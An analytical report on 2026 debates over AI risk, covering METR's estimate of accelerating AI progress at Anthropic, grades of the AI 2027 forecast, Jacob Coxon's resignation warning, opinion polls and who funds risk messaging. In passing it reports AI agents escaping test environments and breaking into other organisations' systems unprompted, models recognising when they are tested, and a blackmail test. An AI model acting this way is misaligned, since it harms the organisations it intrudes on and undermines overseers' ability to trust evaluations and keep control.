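The main reason for the change was a study of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November. According to 凤凰网, METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of tests, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the tests' difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was now responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, which matches the 1.7-fold acceleration in the November forecast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, that much acceleration by November had less than a 4% chance.

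This new evidence came from an outside evaluator, whereas much of the earlier evidence of rapid progress inside Anthropic had come from the company and its employees. However, the 80% is a guess. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the speed-up, but it removed the details behind that conclusion from the public version, so readers cannot check it.

Several prominent people brought their forecasts forward after reading the same study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought they were right to do so but worried that some were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and complained that people should have revised their forecasts months earlier.

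*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a more basic objection. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, so its results provide no new evidence on whether an AI that excels at such research would soon match experts in every other field. A lack of data from those fields could hold it back. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo later that month, put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that they agreed either figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

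The forecasters now also argue for a policy. They had described *AI 2027* as "not a recommendation", but their November post calls for a pause or a substantial slowdown. Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* describes their 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a series of recommendations to the United States. Readers may reasonably take that commitment into account when judging their forecasts. But people who only wanted to frighten the public would have had little reason to publish later dates throughout the second half of 2025.

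### How the predictions have done

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported that progress on the measures they could quantify had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this average relied mainly on measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the team's own estimate, AI was providing only 17% of the predicted boost to research, a serious weakness because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up research. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

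By August the team had raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also lists predictions that failed. In the scenario, China's government starts bringing the country's AI research together under one leading company in mid-2026, but the team found no sign of this. The scenario also gave OpenBrain better security than the real companies had. The largest numerical error was the predicted rise in a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI, which did not happen.

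The forecasters assigned these grades themselves, but other people can check many of the figures. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts by several groups with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

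| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
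| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one that its AI agents had found. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. That conclusion suits his own view, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but he also reports his own misses. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output.

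### What the score leaves open

These successes concern what AI can do, how much it earns and how fast it improves. Nobody can yet check the prediction that AI will kill people in 2030. An accurate start gives little support to the scenario's worst ending. The race and slowdown endings share every event up to the committee's vote, so even if the world matched the story perfectly until then, that would not show which ending was more likely.

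Faster progress can still raise the risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI before 2028, and a 10% chance that AGI arriving so soon would cause a catastrophe. The combined risk is 2%. If new evidence raises the first figure to 50%, the combined risk becomes 5%, although the person has learned nothing new about whether such a system would be dangerous. That would take other evidence, such as research on how AI systems behave and whether people can control them.

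An academic paper from December 2025 rejected the scenario altogether, along with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to its abstract, both works assert that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. That describes *AI 2027* poorly, because the scenario has a second ending in which people survive, and its forecasters were unsure even which decade superintelligence would arrive in.

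Events in 2026 have made two of the paper's premises outdated. It called current models narrow, but general-purpose models have since solved hundreds of open mathematical problems and do a growing share of AI research. It also cited lagging revenues as a sign of a speculative bubble. Investors may still lose money, but revenue has risen faster than even AI 2027's forecasters expected. A third premise, that nobody had observed AI improving itself in a sustained way, is now weaker. METR's study suggests that AI speeds up the development of its successors, although people still take part. The paper's remaining objection, that nobody has observed an AI system with lethal aims that its developers could not correct, still stands.

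## Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before the AI Futures Project moved its forecast back to 2027. His resignation came with a warning about AI catastrophe that may be the most widely seen so far. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He published no experiment, forecast or internal document, so readers had to judge the warning by who he was, who agreed with him and what they already knew.

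### The first eight days

Coxon posted seven messages on X on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Pacific time. He wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were racing to build AI that improves itself. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his central claim, that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. He added that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, though Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not make this decision alone.

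Three Anthropic colleagues publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend. He replied within hours that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, also a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

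By the next day, general news outlets were covering the story. PBS News Hour opened with it, and Huamani (2026) covered it for the Associated Press in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Forlini (2026) reports in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon gave a round of interviews and that the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

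Politicians responded within about two days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". A former British Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP wanted to ban the development of "out-of-control" models. Left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". By 12 September he had published an essay asking the leading American AI companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes the essay as a call for a slowdown, while the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) describes Amodei's response as a plan to keep building. Both descriptions can be right, because a company that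 will slow down only if its rivals do can keep building until they agree. On 16 September, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) quoted Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules to prevent grave harm.

### A hundred million views

Lichtenberg compared the reach of Coxon's warning with that of two earlier resignations.

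| Departure | Words from the warning | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "the world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | "gambling with our lives" | More than 100 million within days |

Coxon's warning therefore had at least 16 times as many views as Leike's and about 100 times as many as Sharma's. Forlini reported over 150 million views on the afternoon of 10 September, and paddo reported 169 million three days later, so nearly nine-tenths of the later total came in the first two days.

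A view means only that X displayed the post, and one user can account for several. Huamani wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million "people", and Lichtenberg at one point referred to the views as accounts, but the number of people was almost certainly lower. Some of them will have scrolled past, and others will have read the posts in full and disagreed.

Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical". If it were, comparing how the two messages were received would be close to a natural experiment. But the sentence he quotes from Leike is about a company's priorities, and a reader could agree with it without thinking anyone was in danger. Sharma's letter was cryptic and full of poetry, as Landymore reported at the time in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. Coxon wrote plainly that AI could kill everyone and gave a date, so an editor could put his words straight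 into a headline.

Expertise in safety does not explain the difference. Sharma had been at Anthropic since 2023, had led its Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it, and had worked on defences against bioterrorism. Coxon had been at the company for four months and did not work on safety.

### Why this warning spread

An availability cascade would explain why the thread spread so quickly, since each person who shared it made it more familiar and more acceptable to share. This explanation is hard to test because almost anything that spreads quickly looks like a cascade afterwards. It also explains the thread's growth better than how it began to spread. Lichtenberg notes that the trigger can be arbitrary, such as which large accounts happen to share a post first, in which case Coxon and his argument need not have been special.

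Lichtenberg's other main explanation is that the public had turned against data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI companies need. Several polling organisations date the turn to February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey opposed building data centres rapidly, and in two other polls at least 71% opposed having one nearby. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found lower opposition, 49%, between 17 February and 20 March, with another 30% neutral. Some of the gap may come from differences in the answers people could choose, and some may come from the later dates of the other polls.

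This hostility was real, but it was mostly about concerns other than extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes 142 protests on 18 July at which local worries included electricity bills, noise and water. Someone who objects to a data centre because of electricity bills may enjoy sharing bad news about AI companies without fearing extinction, so the backlash could explain many of the reposts without explaining much belief in that risk.

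More direct reasons for concern had also emerged that summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' computer systems without anyone telling them to. Some months before Coxon resigned, Kobe Yank-Jacobs had worried in a discussion for The Argument that it might take a crisis to make the public care about AI. The break-ins did limited damage, but readers could now consider predictions alongside events that had already happened.

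On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies might soon fully automate AI research, and that AI could then improve too fast for people to oversee. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow this down deliberately. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Lichtenberg reports more than 1,100 names, while Nolan (2026) reports more than 1,300 in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

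The letter is a useful comparison because most of the proposed causes were already present when it appeared. The public had turned against data centres, OpenAI had disclosed its incident, and over a thousand insiders were speaking at once. Yet Lichtenberg found that no earlier warning, including the letter, produced a political response as quick and bipartisan as the one in September, so those conditions were not enough to cause it.

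Coxon's thread centred on one person who had made a sacrifice, and its message was much blunter than a request for governance tools. Hubinger's reply also let reporters write that an employee still at the company agreed. That reply may have helped the thread spread, but Hubinger may also have replied because it was already spreading. The timing was also favourable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published his own concerns two days earlier, and on the day of Coxon's posts OpenAI was telling reporters about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. Nobody can say how much each of these factors contributed, because there is only one success and a handful of quieter warnings to compare. The data-centre backlash looks less important than the events inside the companies, because it concerned a different complaint.

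### Who added evidence

Coxon made three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that people who build AI fear it could kill everyone, that competition is making their companies act irresponsibly, and that the danger itself is real.

The evidence improved most for the claim about fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky had written in 2023 that researchers were more worried in private than in public, but readers could not check it. This time Hubinger, Marks and Benton confirmed it under their own names, and Amodei largely agreed. Marks also said that senior staff worry more, which was new to most readers, though he gave no numbers. It is now hard to argue that outsiders are merely attributing this fear to the industry.

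Hubinger's most informative statement about the danger was that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to a plan for aligning superintelligence. He leads that work at Anthropic, and the admission was awkward for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Marks added that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both are experts well placed to judge the state of the field. Their judgements support the view that nobody yet knows how to control a much more capable AI, but do not establish that companies will build one soon or that it would kill people.

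Hubinger's 10% figure attracted more attention but is less informative, because it was a personal estimate and he did not show how he reached it. He, Marks and Benton work at the same company and presumably read much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be.

Pachocki's post and the July letter came before Coxon's thread, so neither could have been a reaction to it. Pachocki favoured both voluntary steps to slow development and binding rules. The incidents were even stronger evidence because they did not depend on anyone's opinion. They showed that companies could temporarily lose control of current systems, which is relevant to the larger fear but far short of it.

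The reactions of Cruz, Crow and the British politicians mattered politically but added no information about the danger. Nolan also cited the 2022 AI Impacts survey, which gave a median estimate of 10% for loss of control. She called this close to Hubinger's figure, although the survey question had no time limit. Anyone who had read about the survey in 2023 was seeing the same evidence again.

Axios wrote that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but argued that ignoring people who see unreleased models would be reckless. Their access is a good reason to listen to them, but it would be a better reason to believe them if they had described something in those models that the public had not seen. Coxon mostly pointed to progress that, in his words, "we have all witnessed".

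### The missing proof

The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without evidence of specific negligence that somebody could correct, and predicted that this would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic", because he had revealed no private information about their practices. Forlini, who quotes both journalists, wanted emails, screenshots or an account of a moment when leaders ignored a warning. She also complained that the thread didn't tell ordinary readers what they could do. A friend who covers arts and culture had asked her how to respond to the "impending AI apocalypse", and she found no answer in the thread.

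The criticism is fair as a description. Axios' interview headline called Coxon a whistleblower, which usually means someone who exposes hidden wrongdoing, but he had exposed none. In the interview, Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about the future, since "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

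That answer weakens his charge that neither company is acting responsibly, at least as a report of misconduct at Anthropic. It also shows why there may be no incriminating email to publish. If a company follows its own rules and the project is still too dangerous, as Coxon believes, the evidence would consist of technical arguments and test results. He could have supplied more of these, but he gave Axios only one example, that models now routinely recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic had already published similar results from its blackmail test.

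Forlini disagreed that the thread did more harm than good. She thought a warning without details might make it easier for other researchers to speak, because they would not feel they had to prove a case first. More insiders might then come forward, but if they all speak as generally as Coxon did, readers will learn only that more people are worried.

### Four months at Anthropic and no shares

Accounts of Coxon's career and finances appear to conflict, mainly because writers shortened them. Huamani wrote that Coxon had spent three years doing research "at both Anthropic and OpenAI", which a reader could take to mean three years at each. Axios reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months. If the three years cover both jobs, as Nolan and Stanciuc describe them, he spent more than two and a half years at OpenAI. Most headlines called him an Anthropic researcher, though his inside knowledge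 was mainly of OpenAI.

Coxon wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", but that people at Anthropic understood the risks and felt trapped in the race.

Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their equity vests, or becomes theirs. Coxon left two months too early and received none. Forlini wrote that he "gave up his shares", but he did not yet own them. The shares he would have received may still have been worth a large sum. The size of his grant is not public, but Anthropic was reportedly aiming to list on the stock market as early as mid-October at a value that could approach $2 trillion.

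Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is a good answer to columnists who called the episode marketing and implied that he was promoting Anthropic's shares. He still had a financial interest in AI, however, because he owned equity in OpenAI. That equity gave him a reason to keep quiet about OpenAI, but he spoke about the company anyway.

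Coxon left before his equity vested, which is strong evidence that he was sincere. But sincere people can be wrong, and the money he lost is not evidence of whether AI will kill anyone.

### Errors that copying introduced

Much of the first day's coverage came from two pieces of reporting that multiple outlets carried. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) was an Associated Press story that PBS also carried. Huo's (2026) radio item, *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, appeared on the websites of several NPR member stations.

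Retelling also changed details, sometimes harmlessly. Nolan dated the thread to Monday, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dated it to 9 September. It was already 9 September in London when Coxon posted from the Pacific time zone.

Other changes made the warning seem more authoritative or more urgent. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) called Hubinger "His Safety Chief", although Hubinger leads alignment science and Coxon worked in pretraining. Stanciuc called Hubinger "a serving executive". Hubinger's estimate was for "the next decade", or until about 2036, but paddo's summary gave it as "this decade", which shortens the period by about six years. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, an Indian newspaper's account of the Axios interview, described Coxon's lost equity as "stock options".

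Software also made errors. AInauten's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning of reckless race toward superintelligence*, an automated summary that prints the same two sentences twice, presents the news of "safety researchers leaving a top lab" as welcome. A reader would conclude that Coxon had worked on safety, expertise he did not claim. A program could easily make this mistake because several earlier resignations did involve safety researchers.

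In the OECD database entry *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an AI-generated explanation classifies the resignation as an "AI Hazard", on the grounds that the fears Coxon expressed indicate a plausible risk of future harm. According to the entry, no harm had occurred. But a researcher who later counted hazards in the database would count this warning as if it were a dangerous event, and could then cite the rising total to support the next warning.

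### What the polls asked

Pollsters were soon asking Americans about AI and human survival. Landymore and Common Dreams reported a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed before the end of the month. Two earlier polls provide a baseline. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about extinction in April 2023, and YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question that November.

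| Poll | Date | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 3 April 2023 | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% concerned |
| YouGov | 20 November 2023 | The same | 43% concerned |
| Politico | Published 16 September 2026 | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least "moderate", 17% "almost certain" |
| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worried |
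| YouGov, with The Economist | 18–21 September 2026 | How serious AI's risks are | "Very serious": Democrats 53%, independents 45%, Republicans 29% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% concerned |

The highest figure comes from the most mildly worded question. A person who thinks AI has a 1% chance of threatening human survival could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that it "could potentially" do so. Only 38% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll were very concerned. Politico asked for something closer to a probability, but respondents had to decide for themselves what "moderate" meant.

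Headlines blurred these distinctions. Common Dreams reported that 63% "fear" AI could end humanity, and Landymore's headline described most Americans as "now terrified". The Politico respondents had judged how likely an outcome was, which people can do without fearing it, and the word "now" implies a change that a single poll cannot show.

Support for stopping AI also depended on the options each poll offered. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify pausing its development. When Quinnipiac included slowing down as an option, 47% chose it, while 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Respondents to the Quinnipiac poll were also more worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%), a difference that few headlines about extinction reflect.

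### Whether the coverage changed opinion

The September polls all came too late to show on their own whether opinion had changed. A figure of 73% in late September could follow 60% or 75% in August, and only an earlier poll with the same question would distinguish a jump from no change. Comparing answers to different questions does not help. Android Central reported a survey from late 2025 in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that "AI will destroy humanity". Politico's 63% is ten points higher, but the difference in wording could account for the whole gap.

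Quinnipiac did repeat one question, which asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March, 55% of Americans said it would, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and in September 53% did. This broad judgement did not worsen despite the summer's incidents and Coxon's warning. However, the question was not about extinction, and people may have become more afraid of a catastrophe without changing their minds about daily life.

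YouGov's polls cover the longest period. Concern fell from 46% to 43% between its two polls in 2023, even though Americans heard in that time about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, the one-sentence statement on extinction and the Bletchley Park summit. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

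A general effect of repetition should have moved both groups. Allaham and colleagues found that right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-wing ones in 2022–2024, so the difference is hard to explain by liberals and conservatives using different news outlets. Politics seems a more likely cause. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, before Coxon resigned, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. A YouGov survey from earlier in 2026 also found more Democrats (46%) than Republicans (37%) worried that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race.

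Other attitudes toward AI had been worsening for months. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs, up from 73% in 2025. If a trend was already under way, a high number in September may simply continue it.

A better test would use a poll that happened to be under way on 8 September. Suppose it had surveyed 1,000 people just before Coxon's posts and 1,000 similar people just after, and that 55% of the earlier group and 62% of the later group were concerned about extinction. The margin of error on that difference is about four points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. But the rise could not be attributed to Coxon alone, because the later group would also have heard about OpenAI's mathematical breakthrough. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know which stories each person had seen, or to show people different stories at random.

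Polls are also part of the coverage. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* begins with "a series of warnings" that week, and outlets that had reported the resignation could then report the polls as a new story.

### What followed in the autumn

On 22 September, Linehan (2026) complained in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that coverage of the debate left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". By then the news was already moving on, as the titles of the Center for AI Safety's fortnightly *AI Safety Newsletter* roughly show. Coxon's resignation led the issue of 15 September. The next issue led with the start of a dialogue on AI between the United States and China, and the two October issues led with an accord between six AI companies and the White House and with fears of AI-driven hacking.

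In November the newsletter led first with midterm elections that favoured candidates who supported AI regulation. A later issue led with accusations of recklessness against Anthropic as it went public, and also covered lawsuits over loss of control. A newsletter from an organisation that campaigns on AI risk is a poor measure of public attention, and it would have carried stories about AI risk in any autumn. Still, its subjects had changed from one person's warning to elections, courts and the stock market, where people had to decide what to do about the risk.

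The day after the resignation, the investor Azeem Azhar proposed a test of Anthropic's sincerity. If the company believed in the risk, he wrote in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE, it had better appear in the prospectus for its share sale. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a statement there carries more legal risk than a post on X. But companies also list remote dangers to protect themselves from such lawsuits. Including extinction would therefore have shown mainly legal caution, although leaving it out would have cast doubt on Anthropic's sincerity.

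## Who pays to spread claims about AI risk

There are no reports that anyone paid to spread Jacob Coxon's thread, but much other material about AI reaches its audience because someone paid for it. Funders have sponsored videos about extinction, given grants to reporters and bought advertisements for lighter regulation. This spending can make a claim familiar to millions of people without adding any evidence for it.

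### ControlAI and the YouTubers

ControlAI, a British non-profit, pays YouTube creators to help tell the public that AI could cause human extinction. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and an episode that ControlAI sponsored of SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, drew 1.8 million. All the videos on its own channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026. These figures come from *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted in April 2026.

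Each sponsored video had roughly 200 times as many views as ControlAI's whole channel. Most people who watched the SciShow episode presumably came for SciShow and would also have watched an episode on another subject. ControlAI paid to reach an audience that already trusted the presenters.

A sponsor's control over the content depends on the arrangement. For one animated video about extinction, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, worked on the script with one of the channel's writers, and ControlAI commented on several drafts. The Post did not report who had final say over the SciShow script or how much ControlAI paid.

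Grants and fellowships usually give creators more control over what they make. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has funded 30 projects through a digital media programme whose application form lists a budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made in that time concerned AI's impact on society, a topic that would have included job losses.

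The physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder described a much stricter offer in September 2026. According to Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026) ("Who is making us anxious about AI"), a lobbying agency offered her a large fee to warn that AI would destroy humanity. The agency had already written the script, chosen the papers she should cite and decided how frightened she should look, but it would not say who was paying. She refused. Her account is the only evidence of the offer, and nothing links it to ControlAI or any other named group. She added that people pay for optimistic claims about AI in the same way and that most such deals stay hidden.

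Sponsored creators do not always share the sponsor's view. Green, who made a sponsored episode, told the Post that he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He still took the opposing view seriously, and he had also interviewed critics of AI hype without payment.

Some campaigners treat repetition as a goal in itself. On Manifund, a website where people apply for grants, a video-maker proposed to explain the extinction threat clearly and to get people to encounter the subject more often each day. A clear explanation could give viewers an argument to assess, but more frequent exposure would make the claim more familiar, which can make it seem truer whether or not it is.

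Creators also have an incentive to publish alarming claims without a sponsor. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told an audience at the Frame Fellowship that his video about Anthropic's blackmail test did poorly at first. He found a detail deep in Anthropic's report that let him replace "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video then got 10 million views.

### Reporters on a grant

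The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays journalists. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes three months of training followed by nine months in a newsroom. Past hosts include CBS News, TIME and MIT Technology Review. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists $26.0 million in grants to the centre between 2022 and 2026. Of this, 89% came from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and 8% came from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. Moskovitz and Tallinn have both given heavily to AI safety work and were early investors in Anthropic.

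In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to non-profits that criticised it. OpenAI complained to NBC about the reporter's funding, not the content of the story. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and the story mentioned the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's funders. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that NBC then quietly added a disclosure.

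OpenAI had a point about disclosure, since readers should not have to learn of such a connection from the company under investigation. But the institute has provided less than 1% of Tarbell's funding, and the connection has no bearing on whether OpenAI's lawyers sent the threatening letters.

Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that the centre "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". People at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media agreed that fellows answer to the newsroom's own editors, though none would say so on the record. These rules match the usual standard. In its guidelines, the American Press Institute advises newsrooms not to let funders review articles before publication or dictate their conclusions.

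Rules like these stop a donor from rewriting a story, but they do not affect which reporters get paid or which subjects get more reporters. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* accepts that fellows' articles go through the same fact-checking as any others, but objects that big donations bring "structural advantages" and mentions that NBC News had announced major layoffs that October. This seems right to me as a description of subsidies, whatever the donor's cause, since an outlet losing staff will cover more of whatever somebody else pays it to cover.

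The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* goes further and claims that Tarbell's money buys coverage of AI "as a slow-motion apocalypse". Testing that claim would require comparing fellows' articles with those of other reporters on the same beat, which The Dossier does not do. Tani found that some fellows' stories were positive about AI and that others criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several fellows have interviewed, wrote that they had usually read the paper and made fewer factual errors than most journalists. He was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time, so he was hardly neutral, but his praise is specific. MIT Technology Review, which hosts Tarbell fellows, published a report that helped to deflate the Moltbook scare.

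Tani still advises editors to think twice before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view, because trust in the media is so low. Semafor, where he works, had briefly taken a fellow itself. When he asked a media ethics expert about the arrangement, the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

The sums have since grown. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that Tarbell will give $10 million to newsrooms and other reporting projects by the end of 2027. The first grant is $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR podcast with two well-known technology journalists, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*.

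Philanthropists also fund journalism that is hostile to extinction warnings. The Pulitzer Center gives reporters up to $25,000 each to investigate AI. Its *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* accuses large technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". One of the center's new fellows works at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which has also hosted Tarbell fellows.

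OpenAI funds newsrooms too. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that in September 2026 the company promised another $10 million to a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, half in cash and half in credits for its own products. Two months earlier it had promised $5 million and $3 million in credits to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. An OpenAI executive quoted in Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) called these partnerships "consistent with our mission". The Lenfest money pays for engineers who build AI tools, not for reporters who cover AI, so it is a less direct route to coverage than Tarbell's. A newsroom that depends on the money may still hesitate to offend the donor. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Google and Facebook each committed more than $250 million to journalism over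 three years, and Facebook's owner later ended most of its funding.

Companies also get a lot of publicity without funding any journalism. Industry news already dominated the British coverage that Brennen and Nielsen studied in 2018, and no campaigning group has as much news to offer.

### The industry's campaign

In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, an American political group that can raise unlimited sums to influence elections. Fortune (2025) reported that it would spend $100 million supporting AI-friendly politicians of both parties. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*, the group's backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Meta started a separate super PAC in California.

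Build American AI, a non-profit offshoot of Leading the Future, runs ads about policy and does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes its aim as federal regulation in place of state laws. In April 2026 a marketing agency working for Build American AI offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 a video to talk about China and AI. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article drawing on Taylor Lorenz's investigation for WIRED, describes sample scripts that blamed China for taking work from Americans, including one with "I'm Team USA!!!" in its last line. The agency wanted creators with left-of-centre audiences, and viewers would not have learned who was paying.

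These videos also warned viewers, in this case about China. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* lists jobs, data privacy and national security among the suggested themes. Huxiu reports that the Future of Life Institute spent $8 million on a campaign for AI regulation, with advertisements in which a mother talked about her child's suicide. It also reports that a public relations firm recruited builders, teachers, parents and veterans to make videos for the institute.

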